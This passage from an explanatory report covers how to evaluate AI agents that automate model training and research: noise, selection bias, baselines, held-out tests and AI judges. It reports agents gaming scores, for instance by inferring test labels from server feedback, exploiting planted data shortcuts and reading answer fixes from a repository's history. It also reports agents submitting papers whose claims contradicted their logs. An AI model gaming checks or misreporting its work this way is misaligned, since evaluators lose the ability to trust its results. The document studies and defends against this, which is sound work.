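Averaging can hide a failure, so Chen and colleagues combine the closed fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions together and takes the nth root. Two agents in *TrainExplorer* show the difference this makes. Their overall scores were nearly the same, 30.77 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.30 for Kimi K3. The table gives the share of the gap that each agent closed on six of the seven tests, using the official model's score instead of a perfect score as the top of the gap.

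| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Function calling | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| School mathematics | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Health advice | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Coding | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The agents have almost equal arithmetic means. But Kimi K3's model for function calling scored zero, the same as the untrained model, so Kimi K3's geometric mean is also zero.

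The geometric mean is extremely sensitive near the baseline. If Kimi K3 had closed 1% of the gap on function calling, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 0.35. That 1% is less than one point on the test, a change that seed noise could produce. The geometric mean also can't distinguish a slight decline from a disastrous one, because Chen and colleagues give an overall score of zero in both cases. An evaluator should therefore publish the separate results alongside any average.

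### A simple search with the same budget

An agent that trains hundreds of models will probably find some improvement even if its choices are poor. To see what the agent's judgement adds, an evaluator can give a much simpler search the same starting code and computing budget. Random search, for example, draws settings such as the learning rate at random from a range of sensible values, trains a model with each combination and keeps the best. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, but this inflation largely cancels out if both searches make the same number of attempts.

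*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) tests an agent that learns to improve a small language model in five-minute experiments. Its baselines include random search and a similar loop run by an agent without the extra learning. It also lists a "human expert", but this is the manually tuned code that the search starts from. Beating it shows that the agent improved its starting point, not that it outperformed an expert who had the same time to search.

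Simple loops can be hard to beat. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Autoresearch, the simple loop that Karpathy published, had an average normalized improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the leading strategy and 0.132 for the weakest. A single strategy's results had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across tasks, so the gap between the top two doesn't show which is better. A good result is therefore not evidence that an elaborate search strategy helped unless a plain loop does worse.

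Other agents can also serve as a baseline. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 AI models on a "speedrun", where the goal is to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 (53.6%), and GPT-5.5 only 3,234 (8.1%).

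Prime Intellect also compared each model's best run at equal budgets of time, experiments or generated text. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons, so they did not win just by running more experiments. The company attributes their lead to better experimental practice, such as testing borderline ideas on several seeds and retesting old ideas after the recipe changed. Smaller differences between models are less reliable, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Opus 5, for example, finished only 10 steps ahead of Kimi K3.

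The 81.7% figure applies only to this starting point and this record. Prime Intellect cites a related test by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. That test had a shorter time limit and a different human target, so the two percentages can't be compared.

A simple search doesn't show how well people would do. How well the search does also depends on the options its designer gives it. A search over a list of sensible settings draws on a lot of human knowledge, whereas a search that edits code at random would nearly always break it. Cost is also an obstacle for large models, because giving the simple search the same budget as the loop doubles the total cost.

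### Predictions from smaller models

Experiments on small models can provide a baseline for a large model that nobody else has trained. The method has five steps:

1. Fix the training recipe, including rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to the size of the model.
2. Train models at several small sizes, with more than one seed at each size.
3. Fit a curve to the results.
4. Use the curve to predict the large model's result, and write the prediction down before training it.
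5. Train the large model and compare.

If people wrote the recipe, the evaluator can use the prediction in place of the missing human result, comparing the loop's large model with what the human recipe would probably have achieved at that size. If the loop wrote the recipe, the comparison shows whether the large run went as expected.

The curve for pretraining usually describes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and often has this form:

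L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing, E is the floor on the loss, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the computing of the one before, have losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The improvements are 0.40 and 0.32, so each improvement is 0.8 times the last. A fourth run with ten times more computing should improve the loss by about 0.26, for a loss of about 2.52.

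Prediction errors grow as we extrapolate further from the measured runs. If noise had made the middle loss 3.11, the prediction for the next run would fall only from 2.52 to 2.50, but the prediction for a run with 1,000 times the third run's compute would fall from 2.16 to 2.06. That difference is more than half the improvement predicted from the last tenfold increase in compute.

Test scores are harder to predict than loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's loss on a test, then converted the loss into accuracy. Using small models that took 1% as much compute to train as the targets, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but their errors were larger on four others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream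 Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

Post-training adds a difficulty because its stages often optimize different kinds of loss. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers can fit curves for some post-training methods once the recipe is fixed, but know of no stable law that holds when the recipe changes. An automated loop changes the recipe as it searches, so the evaluator can't fit a curve to its search history. Someone has to rerun the final recipe at several sizes.

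Often the loop only needs to know which of two recipes is better, which is easier than predicting a score. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training models on 25 data sets at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. When they used the ranking of data sets at 150 million parameters to predict which of two would be better at 1 billion, they were right about 80% of the time. None of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried gave better decisions for the same amount of computing. This accuracy is useful when trying many ideas, but about one choice in five was wrong even though the larger model was only about seven times the size. The comparisons were between pretraining data sets, so post-training recipes might be more or less predictable.

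### Do the gains that agents find carry over?

Karpathy's loop is an encouraging case because its 20 changes came from a 12-layer model and sped up a 24-layer model by 11%. Both models are tiny by current standards, though, so this is evidence about only one modest step up in size.

Some gains on this task are unlikely to carry over so well. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on Karpathy's five-minute task and kept seven improvements from about 75 experiments. Some of the changes fitted more training steps into the five minutes, which would help a larger run only if it had the same bottleneck. Another change widened the model, from 50 million to 94 million parameters. That is partly a finding about which size suits a five-minute limit, and it doesn't help someone who has already decided to train a 550-billion-parameter model. The same change corrected the learning rate, so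 it is unclear how much of the gain came from the width.

Prime Intellect does not have "strong conviction" that methods from its speedrun would work in real model training, and it reports no test on a larger model. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques behind its best results resemble published ones, which other people may already have tried on larger models, so it is somewhat easier to judge whether they would work there.

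A choice that helps in one setting can hurt in another. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent from a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier to a 22-million-parameter one. Turning off mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images, improved accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first setting, but turning it on improved accuracy by 0.77 in the second. The agent did not recheck its old choices until a person prompted it to. The number of image categories also rose from 10 to 100, and the paper attributes the reversal to that increase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. But real projects often change the data along with the size, so the same problem could easily arise there.

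Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for transfer. For each of their ten faults, they took a method that agents had developed on a small model and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The gains on held-out tests persisted. But Anthropic has reported that a method found by an automated search failed to carry over to a production model, so success across a few small open models doesn't guarantee further transfer.

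Going from 30 to 550 billion parameters is an 18-fold increase, much larger than the sevenfold increase behind the 80% figure in *DataDecide* or the increases of up to 4.7 times that Chen and colleagues tested. A prediction for a model that much larger should have a wide margin of error. If the large model did worse than predicted, the evaluator would not know whether the recipe was poor at that size or the curve was wrong. Training at one or two sizes in between would help distinguish these explanations, and would take much less compute than another run at 550 billion.

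### Results that a computer can check

Some research results need no baseline because a computer can check them directly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it is correct, no matter who wrote it or whether anyone else could have. A reader only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

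In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). A proof checker would normally catch a sign error, because the steps after it would no longer follow. Mathematicians have to read the other 400 or so manuscripts to find any mistakes.

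Even a perfect checker judges results one at a time, so it doesn't measure how reliable the system is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A reader who saw only the checked proofs could not calculate that percentage. A checker also doesn't judge whether a theorem is important.

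Other results are partly checkable. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models for mathematical objects that are as large or as small as possible while obeying certain rules. A program can confirm that an answer obeys the rules, and in 64 of the problems mathematicians have proved a bound that no answer can beat. When larger is better, the score for an answer of size a is

max(0, ln(a / h) / ln(b / h))

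where h is a reference answer and b is the bound. An invalid answer scores zero. If the reference is 100 and the bound is 200, an answer of 141 scores about 0.5. In 30 of the 64 problems the reference is the best published result, so a positive score means that the model has beaten it. A low score is harder to interpret, because there may be no object that reaches the bound.

A trained model has no equivalent certificate. A program can check narrow claims about it. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, for example, a fixed program accepts a record only if the recipe beats the target by a small margin on average over eight training runs, which leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. But this only establishes the recipe's loss on one data set. Nobody has a formal definition of a good assistant that a program could check. A more precise claim, such as that the model never reveals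 a password, covers far more possible conversations than anyone can test. A checker can't verify such claims from the model's weights either, because they are billions of numbers rather than a series of steps it could follow.

Tests on a sample of prompts can provide statistical evidence instead. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%, because 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a model that answers ten million such prompts a day could still make 30,000 mistakes daily. The error rate could be much higher on other kinds of prompts.

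## Can a score be trusted after the loop has optimised it?

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will usually finish with a high score, even if its model is no better. When scores are noisy, the top candidate is often one whose score the noise happened to raise. The loop may also fit the proxy metric, improving on the particular material that the score uses but not on the wider skill. This probably happened when Shi and colleagues' development score rose well ahead of their leaderboard score. Finally, the loop may hack the reward, for example by finding the answers instead of working them out.

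These problems need different checks. Repeating the test on the winner removes the effect of luck. A model that has learned the quirks of one test will do well on it every time, so only different test material would reveal the problem. Reward hacking can still raise the score on a new test with the same loophole, so someone may have to look at how the model earned its points.

### How much can luck add?

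Suppose a loop trains K models that are all equally good. Each has the same true score μ, and random noise with standard deviation s shifts the score that the loop sees:

observed score = μ + s × z

Here z is a random draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loop keeps the model with the highest z. If Φ(t) is the chance that one draw is below t, the chance that all K draws are below t is Φ(t)^K. For eight models this equals one half at t ≈ 1.39, because 0.917⁸ ≈ 0.5. So half the time, the best of eight looks at least 1.39s better than it is. The average is slightly higher, since the largest draw is occasionally very large:

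expected inflation = s × e(K), where e(K) = ∫ t d[Φ(t)^K]

| Number of equally good candidates | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6s |
| 8 | 1.4s |
| 20 | 1.9s |
| 150 | 2.6s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |

If every model has a true score of 60 and the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation (s) of one benchmark point, the highest of eight measured scores will average about 61.4, and the highest of 150 about 62.6.

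Testing the winner again removes this bias. The loop chose the model because its old z was high, but the new z is independent of the old one and averages 0, so the expected new score is 60. A single new score would still fall anywhere between 58 and 62 about 95% of the time, but the average of four new scores has a standard deviation of half a point.

When the loop's best score is checked by rerunning the same configuration, the original score has to be left out of the average, because it was selected for being high and may owe part of that to luck. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which describes a self-improving detector of medical deepfakes, reports a best single result of 87.0. Two new runs of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5. The paper averages all three to get 79.3, which it calls statistically indistinguishable from a control that did no learning. The two new runs alone average 75.5,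 about four points below the control.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the best score is usually part luck and part improvement. If their true scores have a standard deviation of q, the expected luck in the winner's score is

e(K) × s² / √(s² + q²)

With s and q both equal to one point, the best of eight looks about 2.0 points better than the average candidate. About 1.0 of that is real and 1.0 is luck. A search through noisy scores can therefore find real improvements, but it will overstate them.

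The relevant s is often smaller than the noise in a single score, because only noise that affects candidates differently can inflate the winner's score. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which examines a tool that tries many models and picks the best on the test set, points out that all the candidates answer the same questions, so if the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together and the choice of winner doesn't change. Even so, on 78% of data sets the tool's gap to its best competitor was smaller than the inflation the paper predicted from selection alone.

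Luck can also change a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A developer who could submit both copies privately and publish the better score would have gained four places without changing the model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for automated searches that tuned the prompts of eleven open models. Reporting the best prompt's score gave results 1 to 3 points above the paper's reference on average. Some of that gap is real improvement, because the reference chooses almost evenly among the shortlisted prompts. A fairer comparison is to choose the best prompt on some of the questions, score it on the rest, and average over several random splits.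 For each combination of subject and search method, this gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than reporting the best prompt's score directly. The difference is small, but many of the gains reported for such loops are no larger.

### Should the evaluator retest the checkpoint or the recipe?

A lucky training run can produce a checkpoint that really is good. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on function calling, while the developer's own version got 67%. That checkpoint would probably also do well on new questions. But the agent's average on function calling was 30.8, with a standard deviation of 50.8 across runs, so anyone who ran it again should expect a much worse result.

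An evaluator who wants to use one checkpoint should test it on new questions. Checking whether a recipe works requires training again with new seeds, which takes much more compute, and people often leave it out. The error bar on a benchmark score usually covers only the choice of questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that error was ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

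*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives an example in which retraining changed the winner. Metoyer searched for extra rewards, such as a bonus for picking up an object, that would help an agent learn to solve small grid-world puzzles. An adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, and a random search each tested 120 candidates with three seeds per task. The best adaptive candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one scored 0.610.

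Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search with ten new seeds per task. The scores of all three from the adaptive search fell, by 0.10 to 0.18, and those of all three from the random search rose, by 0.02 to 0.11. The random search now had the best candidate, scoring 0.632 against 0.596 for the adaptive search's best. The falls are about what one would expect if luck had helped those candidates get selected. The rises are harder to explain, because the random search also picked its best from 120 candidates. The two groups were retrained with different new seeds, so perhaps the random group's seeds were easier. In a final test with 20 more seeds, Metoyer found no significant difference between the two chosen rewards on the tasks used in the search.

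### What can one large run show?

Repeating runs takes little time and compute for small models. Suppose two recipes differ by one point and s, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, is also one point. With n runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n), so it takes eight runs of each to make the difference twice its standard error. Those 16 runs take 80 minutes on one chip if each lasts five minutes, but 16 weeks on a whole cluster if each lasts a week. Shi and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a training run costs a thousand times as much for their 30-billion-parameter model as for one with 124 million parameters.

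If the worker that measured noise produced one score per round, it produced only four scores in the whole campaign. A standard deviation estimated from four scores is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

Some loops are more selective about which runs they repeat. The one in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures seed noise before it credits any improvement. It then tests each change with one seed, and adds a second only if the first result is too close to judge. At the end it reruns the top few candidates with new seeds. Skipping the second seed saves a lot of computing when most changes are clearly good or bad, but late in a search most are probably too close to judge from one seed.

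When even two runs are too expensive, the variation in scores between checkpoints gives a rough idea of the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten differing only in their initial weights and ten only in the order of their data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run. The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. An evaluator with one large run can therefore see which benchmarks are too noisy to trust, and can average scores over the last few checkpoints to reduce the noise.

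This method can't detect whether the whole run was lucky, because the checkpoints all share one seed. A strong correlation also doesn't mean that the two kinds of noise are the same size. Finally, these were pretraining runs. In a short post-training run, scores may still be climbing at the end, which would look like noise.

The evaluator can also test the untrained model twice. This needs no training, so it is practical for models of any size. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, and it appeared to have learned six of them and forgotten nine. Most of the changes came from the way the server groups requests. When they estimated the success rate on each problem from 128 answers instead of one, only one false change remained. Without this control, an evaluator could easily mistake such changes for the effects of training.

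The control doesn't measure seed noise, though. For one training method, Xu and colleagues found that the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, depending on the training seed, so a single run could show either a net gain or a net loss. They recommend using at least three seeds.

A single large run can support a claim about a large gain. If a model goes from 40 to 70 on a test with about two points of noise, luck is not a plausible explanation. But a single run can't show whether one recipe is one point better than another.

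### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic published in April 2026, shows how much a very high score can leave unresolved. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find better ways of training a strong model (4 billion parameters) using only labels from a weaker one (0.5 billion). The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The score was performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues had used.

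For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000. Each agent had its own isolated computer and a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. They could submit as often as they liked. The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap.

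Several of the methods were fairly simple. One trained first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and recovered 0.68. Another used the strong model's predictions to estimate which of the teacher's labels were wrong, and recovered 0.78.

Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

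#### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers and had tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. The agents found other routes:

- On mathematics problems, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also learned to group solutions by the model that had written them, since some models were right more often.
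- Some agents worked out test labels from how the server's score changed when they changed a prediction.
- Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified hacked entries. Neither account reports how much seed selection contributed to the 0.97.

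Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose the full gap was 20 points of accuracy and each score had one point of noise. The best of 150 equally good methods would gain about 2.6 points by chance, or 0.13 of the gap. The agents' lead over the researchers was 0.74 of the gap. Repeated seed selection could increase the chance gain, because each generation starts from the last one's winner, but probably not enough to explain most of the lead.

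#### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods found on chat data to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

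The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. According to the technical report, the method tested corrects the teacher's labels and had recovered 0.78. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a test of the best method, which had recovered 0.97, but that method may never have had a production test.

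A gain within the noise doesn't show that the method has no effect. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's opinions poorly, since they asked only for a one-letter choice between two responses. They also think that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific models and data the agents used to develop them. Both explanations are plausible, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish them.

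This study had a human baseline on the same task, which the runs at 120 and 550 billion parameters lacked. The baseline showed that the agents did far better than two researchers who had a week. It could not show whether the agents' methods would work on other data or a larger model, because the human and automated scores came from the same small models and chat data. Anthropic had to run further tests to find that out. Neither account gives a production result for the researchers' best method, which might have done no better.

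### Held-out tests

A held-out test is the most useful single defence, because it can expose luck, overfitting and many kinds of hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting shortcuts in three data-modelling tasks. In one task, each source, such as a person or device, supplied many rows, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it. This lookup was useless on a hidden test that used new sources.

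Seven frontier agents exploited the planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, according to two AI judges. On the two tasks that measured prediction error, the median gap between the hidden and public error was 1.005 in runs that the judges called hacking and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the hidden test revealed how little the flagged solutions had learned.

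Half the runs included an explicit warning against this kind of overlap, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. That makes it hard to argue that the agents were only doing what the instructions asked, even if looking up a known customer's history is normal practice. An instruction not to cheat is therefore a poor substitute for a test that is hidden from the loop.

The hidden score can also guide the search without the working agent seeing it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system that rewrites the code of its own research agent. Each version of the agent sees public scores while it works on a set of tasks. A separate outer loop then keeps or rejects that version according to its score on private data. The system tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, raising the private score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared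 with 0.749 for a human-engineered agent.

The private score was no longer a fair test, because the outer loop had used it to choose among about a hundred versions. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the final agent on four benchmarks that the search had not used. It matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all of them, which is much stronger evidence than the 0.778. An earlier version beat the final one on two of the four, so the last few accepted rewrites may not have been general improvements.

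A held-out test can catch methods that rely on giveaway patterns in the search material only if it doesn't contain the same patterns. Wen and colleagues used separate test sets that were harder or came from other sources, but the mathematics and coding sets still contained those patterns, so methods that relied on them passed. Wen and colleagues recommend using several subjects during the search and testing the results on entirely new data sets.

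### Submission limits and plans made in advance

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often a loop can see its score suppressed hacking only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Limits are also a weak defence against luck, because the score inflation it causes grows slowly with the number of attempts. Cutting 150 scored candidates to eight removes less than half of that inflation.

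Another defence is to write down the method and the test before any results exist. Metoyer published the search settings, the random candidates, the seeds and every planned comparison before any search run, and about an hour and a half before the final evaluation began. Readers can check that Metoyer didn't choose the comparisons afterwards. The paper reports that the adaptive search's reward beat all three planned alternatives on a new task, but did not beat the random search's reward on either of the old ones.

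A plan made in advance doesn't make the result robust. When Metoyer gave the agent a new action that earned the extra reward without any progress on the puzzle, the average score on one task fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Metoyer had predicted this collapse in writing, which makes the finding more convincing, but the search did nothing to prevent it because the exploit didn't exist while the search was running. This evidence also doesn't compare loops with and without such plans, so the case for the plans rests mostly on the general argument that they limit cherry-picking.

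### Diagnostics that reject high scores

Some invalid results look suspicious only when someone examines what the model did. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trains models by reinforcement learning and examines their behaviour as well as their scores. The agent can also write new diagnostic tools when the existing ones don't explain a result.

In one run, researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. An early version scored 48.80%, up from 30.19% before training. Diagnostics showed unusual use of commands that display a project's history and a sudden increase in response length. The model had been reading the correct fixes in that history. When the researchers removed access to it, the same version scored 31.04%. The best legitimate version eventually reached 38.16%, so a loop that selected versions by score alone would have chosen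 the invalid one, which scored more than ten points higher.

A second rejection is harder to judge because the higher score may have been real. A smaller model's score rose from 29.71% to 33.28%, but the average number of steps per attempt roughly doubled to 76, and many attempts were long and still failed. The system rejected that version and kept one that scored 31.49%. The diagnostics showed that the model was becoming inefficient and perhaps unstable, but they did not show that it was cheating.

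Chen, Shi and colleagues also argue that richer diagnostics lead to better models. The first three versions of the bug-fixing model, which the agent chose mainly by score, levelled off at 33.33%. Later versions, developed with more detailed diagnostics, reached 38.16%, while the best human-designed recipe got 33.77%. But the early and late versions came from the same run, and the later ones benefited from more attempts. A second run that continued with scores alone would be a better test. Each version was trained with only one seed, and the bug-fixing test had just 77 problems.

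People approved the training runs and confirmed which versions to keep, so the study doesn't show how the diagnostics would perform without supervision. It also can't show how many hacks the diagnostics missed. An evaluator could measure that by planting known loopholes, as Prasad and colleagues did, and counting how many the diagnostics find.

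## Can written criteria and AI judges replace a human result?

When nobody has solved a problem, an evaluator can write down conditions that any acceptable solution must meet. An expert can often do this because recognising a good solution takes less knowledge than finding one. For example, a doctor can say that a new painkiller must work for eight hours without damaging the liver, even if nobody has found such a drug.

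If an expert chooses the written criteria well, a solution that fails any of them is unacceptable, but one that meets them all might still be poor for a reason the expert didn't think of. Criteria are therefore better for rejecting bad work than for confirming good work.

### Fifteen open problems

Lee and colleagues tested this approach in *Into the Unknown*. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists chose papers of their own, proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published, and listed what the study would have to achieve. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. About half are exploratory tasks, such as finding where a theory stops working, so the agent has no single number to improve.

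Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' notes into detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to its drafts. An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and instructions that state every condition. It has internet access and no time limit. It must submit a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments, which then face three tests:

- **Integrity:** the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every number in the paper must match the logs.
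- **Completeness:** the submission contains everything the task requires, such as a plan written before the experiments.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

To pass a test, a submission needs the top rating on every item in it.

### One problem and its criteria

One problem builds on a 2019 paper about X-ray experiments. Measuring a sample at every point would take too long, so a program measures a few points, estimates the rest and chooses where to measure next. The agent has to invent a better rule for choosing the next point than two existing rules, SMART and gSMART. After the scientist's edits, the criteria include these:

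- On at least four of five test functions, the new rule must need no more than half the measurement budget to match the error that both older rules reach with all of it.
- On each of those functions, its error must be at least one standard deviation below theirs at most of the budgets tested.
- The paper must report the same measures of accuracy and uncertainty for all three rules.
- The agent must choose its settings by one procedure for all five functions, without tuning any of them by hand.
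- The logs must match the paper's account of how the agent chose those settings.

For example, if the older rules reach an error of 0.10 after 200 measurements, the new rule must reach that error within 100. The scientist could specify this without knowing what the winning rule would look like.

The edits also show why expert review of the criteria matters. The draft required success on a "vast majority" of the functions, which one judge might read as three and another as five. It also relied on the false assumption that a software package already contained SMART and gSMART. A rule that works on five artificial functions could meet even the corrected criteria and still fail on real X-ray data.

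### What the agents produced

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions passed all three tests, and 114 failed the integrity test. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also passed the integrity test but did not meet the scientist's conditions for success.

The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed the integrity test, and how many would have passed each test if passing required only 90% of the items.

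| Agent | Integrity (all items) | Integrity (90%) | Completeness (90%) | Sufficiency (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall score of zero is partly due to the strict rule that every item must get the top rating. GPT-6 Astra got that rating on 84% of the items about the scientific direction. If its failures were independent, it would pass a list of 20 such items only about 3% of the time. The rule also seems stricter than some of the scientists intended. In one chemistry problem, the goal was to cut the number of demanding calculations fivefold, and the scientist wanted partial credit for a twofold or threefold cut. Under the rule, a threefold cut would probably fail that item,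 just as no cut would.

The judge also found inadequate files or records in 128 submissions, more than the 83 that missed scientific targets. So the agents did not do everything the scientists asked, but some of their results may still be useful.

The integrity failures are more worrying. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones, so much of this may be carelessness rather than fabrication. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of the plan, so the check showed that all 41 listed runs had finished.

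### How reliable was the judge?

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to each review three anonymous AI-written follow-ups. The researchers split the reviews into separate criticisms, then checked whether the written criteria covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it.

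| Question to the expert | Criticisms | Covered by the criteria | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge did very well on the question the criteria were designed for, but on quality and impact it reproduced only about 48% of the experts' criticisms (0.75 × 0.64). One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this point, and the judge confidently rated the paper well on both because the paper compared its method with many earlier ones.

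This check starts from faults that experts found and measures how many the judge also finds. It doesn't measure how often the judge reports faults that an expert would dismiss. Such false alarms could matter a lot when one failed item is enough to reject a paper.

The check also can't show whether GPT-6 Astra grades its own papers too generously, because the experts reviewed only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a bias would have raised the grades of GPT-6 Astra's papers, so it wouldn't explain why they failed the sufficiency test, but it could have contributed to the 11 passes on integrity. The ranking of the agents is therefore less certain than the finding that none of them succeeded.

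Claude Opus 5.5 also graded 52 of the submissions four times each. It gave the same overall grade every time to 58% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra, so Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge. But a judge with a fixed bias would also be consistent, and Lee and colleagues compare each judge only with itself. Comparing the two judges' integrity verdicts on GPT-6 Astra's papers would be an easy first test of whether GPT-6 Astra favours its own work.

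### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured favouritism on tasks where a program can determine the right verdict. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = (wrong passes for the judge's own answers) / (wrong passes for unrelated models' answers)

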